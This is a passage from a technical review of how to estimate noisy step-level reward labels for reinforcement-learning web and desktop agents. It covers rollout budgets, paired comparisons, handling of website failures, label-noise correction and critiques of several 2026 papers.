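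Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because the ICC stabilizes at about those trial counts. But part of the early change in the ICC comes from how they estimate it. They compute $\sigma_b^2$ from the observed averages, which are noisy when there are few trials, so the ICC starts too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.304 with 64. A stable ICC therefore doesn't show that the recommended number of trials makes a label accurate enough.

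### The number of independent runs

For a step with value $Q$, the number of independent runs that gives a standard error of $\epsilon$ is

$$n = \frac{Q(1-Q)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

| Standard error | Runs if the value is 0.5 | Runs if the value is 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.02 | 625 | 225 |

Getting a label within 0.1 of the true value about 95% of the time requires a standard error of 0.05, which takes up to 100 runs. Eight runs, a common number in mathematics, give a standard error of up to 0.18.

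"Independent" here means that each run has its own environment draw. Under the variance formula for rollout labels, the label for the click on the cheapest charger needs 25 independent runs for a standard error of 0.10. It needs 76 runs across 19 draws if each draw has four runs, and 272 runs across 17 draws if each has 16. If the developer has only 16 draws, the standard error stays above 0.10 no matter how many runs each draw has.

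### How to spend a fixed budget

If a new draw costs nothing extra, every run should have its own. If it does cost extra, because the developer must prepare an account or wait for the stock to change, let $c_d$ be the cost of a new draw and $c_r$ the cost of a run. The best number of runs per draw is then

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B}\cdot\frac{c_d}{c_r}},$$

where $B$ and $W$ are the between-draw and within-draw variance. For the charger, $W/B$ is about 0.56, so even if a new draw costs ten times as much as a run, the developer should do only two or three runs in each.

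The developer usually has to estimate $B$ and $W$ first. A pilot with two runs in each of 20 draws would give rough estimates. If the two runs in a draw agree much more often than runs from different draws, the environment affects the label, and the remaining runs should go to new draws.

Network faults, stock levels and test versions of a page change at different rates, so the developer should spread the runs over different times, sessions and accounts before repeating any under the same conditions. It is best to vary all three together, because 16 runs on 16 days from one account still give only one sample of anything that depends on the account.

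If a click has the same total variance as before, but 0.12 of the between-draw variance comes from the day and 0.04 from the account, then 16 runs on 16 days from 16 accounts give a standard deviation of 0.125. With four accounts instead of 16, it is 0.15, and with one account it is 0.23. The new draws should also be ones that users would meet. Switching to another country may add a lot of variation, but users who all live in one place wouldn't encounter it.

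Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a benchmark with a fixed total number of trials, adding questions lowers the standard error more than repeating the same ones. If the variance between questions is five times the variance between trials of the same question, 100 questions with four trials each give a 68% lower standard error than ten questions with 40 trials each.

Their paper's first formula for the standard error treats all trials as independent, which overstates the precision. For GPT-5 on FRAMES, with 50 questions and 64 trials each, treating the 3,200 trials as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 percentage points. The reported interval is ±8.5 points, which is what one would expect from 50 independent questions. A developer who counts all the rollouts from one afternoon as independent makes the same mistake.

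### Stopping early

Many steps don't need 25 runs, because the runs that continue from them almost all succeed or almost all fail. A simple rule is to start with four runs in four separate draws, stop if they all agree, and continue to 25 if they don't. For a step with a value of 0.95, this rule saves 21 runs in 81% of cases. For the click on the cheapest charger, it stops too early in 12.5% of cases. Starting with six runs would reduce this to 3%.

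This works only if each run has its own draw. If the four runs share a draw, the rule stops too early for the charger in 66% of cases and labels the click 1 or 0, depending on the stock.

Even four successes in four separate draws are weak evidence that a step always leads to success, since a step with a value of 0.47 produces them about 5% of the time. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure can keep the label cautious by turning four out of four into $5/6 \approx 0.83$. The developer should also store the number of runs with the label, so training can give less weight to labels based on only four.

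### Comparing two actions in the same draw

Sometimes the developer only needs to know which of two actions is better. In a paired comparison, the developer runs both actions in each draw and averages the differences between their results.

Suppose the second action succeeds with probability 0.8 when the charger is in stock and never when it is sold out. Its value is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the original click. If the two actions run in separate draws, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances, $0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49$. If they share a draw, it falls by twice the covariance of their success probabilities:

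$$0.49 - 2 \times 0.16 = 0.17.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to detect an improvement 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no improvement. At their median spread, detecting a difference of two percentage points between two coding agents takes nine runs of each over the full benchmark, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36. By the same standard, telling the two clicks apart takes about 385 runs of each if the runs are drawn separately. Pairing the runs reduces this to 134 pairs, which is still a lot for one decision.

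To analyse the pairs, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different results. In 100 pairs, one would expect 14 in which only the first click succeeds and four in which only the second does. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(|14-4|-1)^2}{14+4} = 4.5,$$

which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. The test assumes that the pairs are independent of each other, so each pair needs a new draw.

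Pairs from one draw can't show what would happen in another. The first click is better by 0.1 whether or not the charger is in stock, but a developer who tests only on a day with stock can't know that. The filter succeeds with probability 0.6 in every draw. Fifty pairs comparing it with the click on such a day would show the click ahead by about 0.3, with a standard error of 0.08, although the click is worse on average. Pairing also doesn't reduce the variance of this comparison, which stays at 0.49 because the filter's success doesn't depend on the stock.

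On a live site, two paired runs may not face the same conditions. The shop may show them different versions of the checkout, and if only one charger is left, the first run to buy it makes the other fail. A simulator or a frozen copy of the site avoids both problems. A developer with only the live site can start the two runs together and swap which account takes which action from one pair to the next.

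### Time, rate limits and purchases

Language models choose actions more slowly than the programs that earlier reinforcement learning used to play games. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, found that a model with 4 billion parameters took three to six seconds to reason and choose an action. Labeling every step of a 20-step run with 25 rollouts per step requires 4,750 further steps if every rollout also ends at step 20. At that speed, taking these steps one after another would take four to eight hours, not counting the time to load pages or return to the starting state.

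Running the rollouts in parallel is faster, but it may trigger the site's rate limit or bot check. If the developer starts one rollout every ten minutes, the 475 rollouts for this run take more than three days. That is too slow for thousands of runs, so developers will have to choose which steps to label, for example only those where the agent considered several actions.

Yu and colleagues avoid the delay by replacing the language model with a program that picks random moves. In 2048, a number puzzle that adds a random tile after every move, this program can finish more than 1,000 rollouts in under three seconds, each with its own random tiles. Training with 10 rollouts per state worked worse than using only the immediate reward, but training with 100 or 1,000 worked better.

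In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle without randomness, 10 rollouts worked better than 100 or 1,000. Yu and colleagues explain that random moves rarely solve the puzzle, so averaging over many rollouts makes all actions look alike. This explanation seems incomplete, because averaging doesn't change the expected gap between two actions, and their training method rescales the gaps. A more basic problem is that the rollouts measure how well a random player would do after each action. More rollouts make that estimate more precise, but the developer may need a different one. In an online shop, a random clicker would almost never buy the right charger, so nearly every label would be zero.

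Some actions can't be repeated, or cost money each time. In a shopping task, this affects the labels of earlier steps as well as the click on "place order", because every successful rollout ends with a purchase. Labeling the first click of a run with 25 rollouts could therefore result in up to 25 real purchases. A practical solution is to stop each rollout on the last page before payment and count it as a success if the order is correct. The label then leaves out payment failures and items that sell out at the last moment. The developer can estimate how often these happen from the smaller number of runs that do place an order, and lower the labels accordingly. This assumes that the final click is equally likely to work however the agent reached it.

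### Learning a value from many runs

A developer can also train a model on many different runs instead of repeating individual steps, so that evidence about one step informs the estimates for similar steps. In *AgentPRM*, Xi and colleagues collect 16 complete runs of each task and need no further rollouts. Their model predicts the value of every step, and they repeatedly adjust it towards a target that combines the run's outcome with the model's own predictions for the steps before the end. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns partly from changes in its own predictions.

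If they don't discount later rewards, their formulas give the following target for a step $n$ steps before the end of the run:

$$\lambda^n R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\lambda^k \hat{Q}_{t+k}.$$

Here $R$ is the outcome, $\hat{Q}_{t+k}$ is the predicted value of the step $k$ steps later, and $\lambda$ is 0.95 (it isn't the environment's share of the variance). For the first step of a six-step run, the outcome's weight is $0.95^5$, or 77%. The target therefore still contains most of that run's luck, which averages out only if the model is trained on similar steps from many other runs.

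Xi and colleagues compared learned values with 16 rollouts from every step of one run per task. The rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens in the simulated shop WebShop and 2.8 times as many in the grid game BabyAI. The learned values also guided agents slightly better. A WebShop agent that chose the best of eight complete runs scored 64.5 with the learned values and 63.5 with the rollouts. When it searched step by step, keeping eight candidates at a time, it scored 76.0 with the learned values and 70.5 with the rollouts.

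The results support the claim that learned values take less compute than rollout labels. They are weaker evidence that pooling gives better labels, because the rollout labels used the hard rule, which counts a step as good if even one rollout from it succeeds. Labels based on the share of successful rollouts would have been a fairer comparison. The learned values also came from 16 different runs of each task, so the model saw a wider range of steps.

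Pooling can help with hidden state. If a charger is in stock in half of the training runs and sold out in the other half, and the page looks the same in both cases, the model will learn a value near 0.5 for the click. No single step needs 25 rollouts, as long as the runs come from enough different days. If the developer collects them all on one afternoon, the values the model learns will reflect only that afternoon's stock.

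But pooling runs across sites also hides important differences between them. Suppose two shops use the same page design, and the same click has a value of 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. If the model's input doesn't identify the shop, it will predict about 0.5 for both, however many runs it is trained on. Repeated rollouts in each shop would reveal the difference. The developer could add the shop's name to the input, but then each shop needs enough runs of its own. It may be sensible to use the learned value for most steps and use live rollouts where the prediction is least certain or a mistake would be serious.

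### Resampling the end of a run

Repeating only the last part of a run takes much less computation than repeating all of it. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues tested this in mathematics and coding in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026). They cut each chain of reasoning after 90% of its length, let the model finish it eight times, and replaced the original reward with the average result. This roughly doubled the computation needed for rollouts. When the original answer was wrong but most continuations were right, they generally also trained on a correct continuation instead of the original.

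They first checked how reliable the original rewards were. When a model had solved a hard problem with a short chain of reasoning, only 74% of the new continuations reached the right answer. So a single correct answer can overstate how good the reasoning was, even when the answer checker makes almost no mistakes.

Training with the averaged rewards raised the score of a 30-billion-parameter model on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, to 95.4%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary GRPO. Eight times as many complete solutions per problem raised the GRPO score only to 91.9%, at a much higher cost. The number of continuations mattered less than one might expect:

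| Continuations per solution | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary GRPO) | 89.2% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 95.4% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 95.2% |

Two continuations already gave most of the gain on the 2026 problems. This is encouraging for developers who can't run many repeats, but the evidence is not very strong. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Qian and colleagues also chose the best version of each trained model by its scores on these same competitions, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. On one of the two coding tests, ordinary GRPO with more solutions per problem scored higher for one model, 74.1% against 72.1%.

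The cut also has to be in the right place. When Qian and colleagues kept a quarter of the reasoning or less, training made the model worse, because the continuations mostly reflected how hard the problem was. When they kept 99%, the answer was often already in the text, so the continuations nearly always agreed.

A shopping run has a similar point after which repeats stop being informative, but it can come much earlier. If eight continuations all start after the agent has seen that the charger is in stock, averaging them reduces the noise from checkout mistakes but not the noise from whether the charger was in stock. As a label for the earlier click, their average has a variance of $0.16 + 0.09/8 \approx 0.17$, compared with 0.25 for a single outcome. The standard deviation falls only from 0.50 to 0.41. Eight runs started before the click, each with its own stock level, would reduce it to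 0.18.

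## Separating environment failures from agent errors

A developer who can run only eight rollouts from a step doesn't want three of them to end in a timeout. If software could recognize the failures that the website caused, the developer could leave those runs out, repeat them, or correct the labels for the expected share of such failures. But the cause is often unclear. For example, if an agent requests forty pages in a minute and the site blocks it, the agent's behavior is partly to blame.

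### Recording why each run ended

Yang and colleagues trained their OpenWebRL agents on live websites and built software to sort failures by cause. Each run has its own isolated browser, so a crash or an old cookie in one run can't affect another. During training, 80 to 100 of these browsers work at once.

The software has separate time limits for starting the browser, carrying out an action and taking a screenshot. It tries several times to open the first page, because connection errors, slow scripts and some bot checks go away on a later attempt. During a run, requests to the browser time out after 45 seconds, and the software retries them up to twice. Retrying a page load is safe, but repeating a click on "add to basket" may add the item twice.

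When a run ends, the software records why. The agent may have finished, run out of steps, written too long a response or broken the required format. Or a browser action may have failed, the isolated browser may have crashed, or the run may never have started. The software also stores error messages, memory use and response times. If the network fails at the start of a run, the software can add the website to a list of hosts to avoid in later training.

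These records are useful, but they show where a run stopped and not always why. A run has ten minutes in total, so a run of 30 steps has an average of 20 seconds per step for the model's reasoning and the website together. If the agent reasons for 15 seconds at each step, it may run out of time on a site of ordinary speed, and the record will look the same as for a slow site.

### The reward for a run that the website ended

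A run gets a reward of 1 if the agent followed the required format and the judge finds the task complete. It gets −1 if it ended because of repeated format errors, and 0 otherwise. According to the appendix, a run that ends with an environment error gets 0 without going to the judge, the same reward as a run where the agent fails the task by buying the wrong charger.

A different rule applies to infrastructure failures and judge timeouts. The software can mark these runs for removal so that they don't directly affect the model. A crashed browser presumably counts as an infrastructure failure and a CAPTCHA presumably doesn't, but Yang and colleagues don't define the boundary or report how many runs they removed.

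A removed run can still affect the others if it is counted in the group average. OpenWebRL uses a form of GRPO with five runs per task. If four runs succeed and a browser crash in the fifth counts as 0 in the average, each successful run gets an advantage of +0.5, even though there was nothing to learn. If the crashed run is removed before the average is computed, each successful run's advantage is zero.

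OpenWebRL also drops every group in which all five runs got the same reward. Yang and colleagues say this removes groups dominated by environment failures, which is true when a site blocks all five runs. But the filter keeps groups in which an outage affects only some of the runs. If outages hit a tenth of runs at random, the filter keeps 41% of the groups in which the agent made no errors, and outages cause every difference in reward within those groups.

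The filter probably drops a lot of data. The researchers collected about 54,000 runs, but the main training used 21,600, from 90 rounds with 48 usable groups each. If the 54,000 includes the 50 later rounds with longer runs, training used 33,600. Roughly 40 to 60% of the runs therefore never contributed to an update.

### What the results can show

The 4-billion-parameter agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 67.0% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 32.0% for the original model and 47.0% for a version that had only imitated 412 successful runs. On the shopping benchmark DeepShop, the corresponding figures were 64.0%, 33.3% and 48.7%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work on live websites despite their faults.

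Yang and colleagues didn't train a version without the retries, the separate time limits or the recorded reasons, so their results aren't evidence that the fault handling caused the gains. In the closest experiment, they removed the filter for groups with identical rewards, and training became less stable. They attribute this to the changing number of usable groups per round, not to environment failures.

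The 67.0% also comes from a test with a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed runs that didn't use this service and attributed 51 to access restrictions, CAPTCHAs and pages that didn't load. They attributed another 27 to the agent's reasoning or knowledge, 13 to misread pages or wrong clicks, and 9 to unclear tasks or the judge.

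For tests without the service, the developer uses a second measure that excludes tasks whose failures it doesn't blame on the agent. This can raise the reported success rate considerably. If an agent solves 40% of all tasks and the developer excludes 51% of its failures, the rate becomes 58%.

### How discarding runs hides mistakes

Excluding runs with environment failures keeps agents from losing reward when a server crashes, which seems fair, but it also discards real mistakes because agents cause some of their own blocks and timeouts.

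Suppose an agent can compare chargers in two ways. If it opens the product pages one at a time, it buys the right charger in 60% of runs and makes a mistake in 40%. If it opens twenty pages at once, it makes a mistake in only 15% of runs, but the shop blocks it in another 40%, which leaves a success rate of 45%. Opening one page at a time is therefore better. But if the developer discards the blocked runs, the success rate for opening twenty pages becomes $0.45/0.60 = 75\%$, and training will teach the agent the behavior that gets it blocked.

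In OpenWebRL, the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning mentioned a CAPTCHA, a denied page or a similar obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7% with training. Runs also became shorter, from 14.0 steps to 8.9, so the number of such steps per run stayed at about two. The higher share may therefore not mean that training makes blocks more common. The figures also count mentions rather than actual blocks, so they don't measure how many blocks the agent caused.

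Discarding runs also favors easy sites. Suppose half the runs are on a shop that never blocks agents and half are on a strict shop that blocks 80% of runs, whatever the agent does. After the blocked runs are discarded, only 17% of the remaining runs come from the strict shop. With five runs per task, only 26% of the strict shop's tasks still have two or more runs to compare. If the developer adds the strict shop to a list of hosts to avoid, the agent gets no practice there, although its users may still want to shop there.

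Yang and colleagues had already removed tasks on unstable and little-used websites when they reduced 292,000 candidate tasks to about 2,200. The filtering probably makes training more efficient, but it also gives the agent the least practice on the sites where it would most need to recover from faults.

Even on a single site, removing runs that hit a fault favors short runs, because they have fewer chances to hit one. The data for imitation training has a similar bias, because the researchers kept the shortest successful run of each task. A run in which the agent recovers from an error page is usually longer than one without errors, so it is less likely to be in the training data.

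Yang and colleagues tested the extreme case of discarding every failure by training the agent only on its own successful runs. Its success rate eventually fell below 30%, while their main method reached more than 50%. This suggests that failures contain useful information, but the success-only method also used a different kind of update and didn't filter out groups with identical rewards, so those differences may explain part of the gap.

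A developer can test for the cause of some failures. When a page doesn't load, a script can open the same page in a fresh browser from another IP address. If that fails too, the site is probably down for everyone, and the developer has a good reason to discard the run. If the page loads, the site is probably blocking the agent's session or IP address. Even then, traffic from the developer's other browsers may have caused the block, rather than the agent's own behavior, so it helps to compare how often the site blocks a slow agent and a fast one running at the same time.

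If blocks are random, weighting can restore the balance between sites. Counting each surviving run from the strict shop five times gives that shop its original share of the data. Weighting doesn't help if the agent's behavior caused the blocks, because the surviving runs then underrepresent the harm that behavior does.

### Retries for failures blamed on the environment

The same problem affects evaluations. *Weblica* criticizes earlier work for selectively discarding failures attributed to the environment and retrying those tasks. According to its comparison of published results, the agent Fara-7B had up to five retries per run and MolmoWeb-8B had up to ten.

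Suppose a website never fails, and an agent succeeds in 40% of its runs there and fails through its own mistakes in the other 60%. If the evaluator wrongly blames the website for a third of these failures and retries those runs up to five times, the reported success rate is 50%. A less reliable agent gets more retries, because it has more failures that the evaluator can wrongly blame on the website.

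*Weblica* instead gives every task the same number of attempts, counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and reports the total number of steps. On Online-Mind2Web, its agent solved 39.2% of the tasks with one attempt, 50.3% with two and 68.8% with eight. This rule treats all failures alike, and the step total shows the extra computation used by repeated attempts.

However, the figure for eight attempts doesn't estimate how often a single run would succeed for a user. Using it also assumes that somebody can recognize the successful attempt, and with real purchases the other seven might have ordered the wrong charger. The relevant figure for a single run is 39.2%, even though it includes website faults among the agent's failures. An evaluator could publish this figure alongside the share of failures attributed to websites, so that readers can adjust it themselves.

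### Correcting labels for known error rates

A developer who can't identify the wrong labels may still know how common they are. Let $\tilde{r}$ be the observed label, 1 for good and 0 for bad. Let $e_-$ be the false-positive rate, which is the probability that something bad gets the label 1, and $e_+$ the false-negative rate, which is the probability that something good gets the label 0. The average observed label is then $e_-$ for bad actions and $1-e_+$ for good ones. Subtracting $e_-$ and dividing by the gap between these two averages moves them to 0 and 1:

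$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r}-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a false-negative rate of 0.20, the corrected label is $(\tilde{r}-0.05)/0.75$. An observed 1 becomes 1.27 and an observed 0 becomes −0.07. A good action gets the label 1 in 80% of cases, so its corrected label averages

$$0.8 \times 1.267 - 0.2 \times 0.067 = 1.$$

For a bad action, the average is 0. Individual corrected labels are still wrong, but the errors cancel over many labels.

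They cancel only if the rates are right. If a shop's pages time out so often that half of the good actions there get the label 0, the same correction gives good actions an average of $(0.5-0.05)/0.75 = 0.6$ instead of 1.

The overall false-negative rate can still be 0.20. If a quarter of all good actions take place in that shop, the rate elsewhere must be 0.10, and the corrected labels for good actions elsewhere average 1.13. Across all sites these labels average exactly 1, but they are wrong on every site. A PRM trained on them could learn to score actions by the reliability of the shop instead of the quality of the action.

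Using the unreliable shop's own rate corrects the average but makes the labels noisier. The correction then divides by 0.45 instead of 0.75, and the standard deviation of the label for a good action rises from 0.53 at the overall rates to 1.11. The developer would need about four times as many labels from that shop for the same precision.

### A corrected reward for desktop agents

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used this estimator to train agents on macOS, Windows and Linux. The judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, receives only the task and the final screenshot and classifies the task as complete or incomplete. The corrected verdict is the reward for the whole run.

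For each of three operating systems, they wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications, or 7,560 tasks in total. They set aside two-thirds for training, along with tasks from three existing datasets, and used the remaining third to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system against labels of the true outcome. They then trained the agent UI-TARS with PPO, either as one model for all three systems or a separate model for each, and tested it on existing benchmarks.

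| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model, corrected verdicts | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Corrected verdicts did better in all six comparisons. The average gain over raw verdicts was 5.1 percentage points with separate models and 1.6 points with one model. (The paper's conclusion says that raw verdicts slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but its results show gains of 10 to 13 points over no training.)

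Removing bias may not have caused these gains. With a single pair of error rates, the correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another, so it never changes which of two runs scores higher. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such a change doesn't affect policy-gradient methods in expectation, although it can affect stability in practice. In GRPO it cancels completely, because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group.

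The correction produced a smaller gain in the single model than in the separate models, although it could matter more in the single model, where rewards from the three operating systems have different error rates. The larger gain in the separate models may come from bigger updates, since dividing by a number below 1 enlarges the rewards. It may also be partly due to chance, because the results give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated training.

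The estimator also corrects a different kind of error from the one a failing website causes. If a server error prevents an order, the final screenshot shows no order, and the verdict "not completed" is correct. The calibration data then contains no error to correct, even if the agent's actions were good. To correct for environment failures, a developer would have to compare the labels with human judgments of the actions.

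Sumyk and Kosovan assume roughly fixed error rates and warn that the rates may change with the task, the interface and the agent's own progress. They suggest estimating them for each application or type of task. This would take a lot of work on the web. Estimating a false-negative rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.05 takes 64 actions that people have confirmed as good. Doing this for each of the 136 websites in Online-Mind2Web would take about 8,700 such actions. An hour-long outage would also end before anyone had measured its error rate.

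### Replacing labels with the model's own scores

A PRM can also help to find wrong labels without known error rates. Xie and colleagues train a PRM on rollout labels for mathematics, after filtering out rollouts in which a later step corrects the one they are labeling. The PRM then scores every training step again. If its score $r$ differs from the label $y$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaces the label:

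$$y_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r-y| > \delta \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The method retrains the PRM on the new labels and repeats this over three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average F1 score for finding errors on four sets of mathematical problems was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 after the three rounds. When the PRM chose the best of eight answers, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but taking the most common answer gave 75.8%.

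The method assumes that few wrong labels remain after the filter, so when the PRM's score strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the score. This is somewhat optimistic, since about three in ten of the filtered labels still disagreed with human labels. The gains suggest that the PRM could learn a useful pattern anyway, probably because many of the errors were scattered over similar steps.

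On the web, the errors may form a pattern of their own. Suppose the PRM recognizes each shop from its pages and learns the average label of good actions there. With a threshold of 0.3, relabeling would have these effects:

| Share of good actions labeled 0 | PRM's score | Labels of 0 become | Labels of 1 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 (unchanged) |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0 (unchanged) | 0.1 |

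The method repairs the wrong labels in the reliable shop, but in the shop that fails 90% of the time, it replaces the few correct labels and keeps the wrong ones. A score of 0.1 may be right for a label meant to estimate the step's value, provided that users would meet the same failures, but it is a serious error for a label meant to show whether the step was correct.

Wrong labels from an outage on one afternoon are easier to correct if the developer also labeled similar steps in that shop on other days. The PRM will then have learned a high score for these steps, so the low labels from the outage will stand out. If all the labels from the shop come from that afternoon, the developer has nothing to compare them with.

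### When the outcome also trains the judge

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, train the agent and its step judge together. The judge rates each step three times, with +1 for a good step and −1 for an error or a step without progress. The run's outcome $O$ is also +1 or −1. The reward for step $i$ is

$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}S_{i,j},$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is verdict $j$ and $\lambda$ is normally 1. The judge learns from the same number: each verdict gets the reward $R_i \times S_{i,j}$, so verdicts that agree in sign with $R_i$ become more likely.

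On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, this training, together with automatic changes to the tasks, raised the agent's success rate from 40.4% to 52.1% on the task types it trained on, and from 16.1% to 21.3% on other types. The judge's accuracy on steps rose from 86.0% to 91.3%, measured against the majority vote of a stronger model rather than human labels. Training the agent on the judge's scores alone worked better than training it on outcomes alone.

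An outage would affect both the agent and the judge. Suppose the agent correctly clicks the cheapest charger, the judge gives two verdicts of +1 and one of −1, and the site then goes down. The step's reward is $-1 + 1/3 = -2/3$. The two correct verdicts each get −2/3 and the wrong one gets +2/3, so training teaches the judge to label the click an error. Without the outage, the correct verdicts would have received +4/3 and the wrong one −4/3. The larger size of these rewards doesn't give the successful run more influence, because the method standardizes the three verdicts' rewards before training.

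With $\lambda = 1$, the outcome always determines which verdicts win when the three disagree. If a shop fails in more than half of the runs, the judge will therefore learn on balance to mark good steps there as errors. With $\lambda$ above 3, an outage could no longer override a two-to-one majority, but outcomes could also no longer correct a majority that is wrong. Wang and colleagues tried $\lambda = 4$ for the judge in the text game ALFWorld. Its accuracy on steps was 57.4%, compared with 55.5% for $\lambda = 1$, but its accuracy in predicting outcomes was 60.2%, compared with 62.4%.

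An outage could also trigger the automatic changes to tasks. When the agent's success rate on a task falls below 20%, a language model rewrites the task to make it easier. The system accepts the new version if the success rate rises but stays below 80%. On a live site, the rate could rise because the outage had ended, and the system would replace a good task unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues tested their method on desktop tasks, a text game and programming problems, so their results don't show how well it would work on live websites.

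### Errors that share a site or an hour

Comparing runs of the same task reduces one part of this problem. If a site randomly marks half of all good runs as failures, every good run in a GRPO group has the same chance of being mislabeled. The comparison becomes noisier but still favors the better runs on average. Comparing runs doesn't correct for an outage that begins between the third and fourth run, or for a site that rejects only one valid action, such as guest checkout.

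A developer could test these methods with the fault-injecting proxy that Kara and colleagues built for *WAREX*. On self-hosted sites, the proxy could cause the same total number of failures scattered over all runs, concentrated on one site, or concentrated in one hour. The developer would then compare the repaired labels with labels from runs without faults. Scattered failures are the easiest case for both the standard correction and relabeling, so good results on them would be weak evidence that the methods work on live websites. The test would also need an agent that can trigger blocks by working too fast, because otherwise discarding every failed request would look like a perfect solution.
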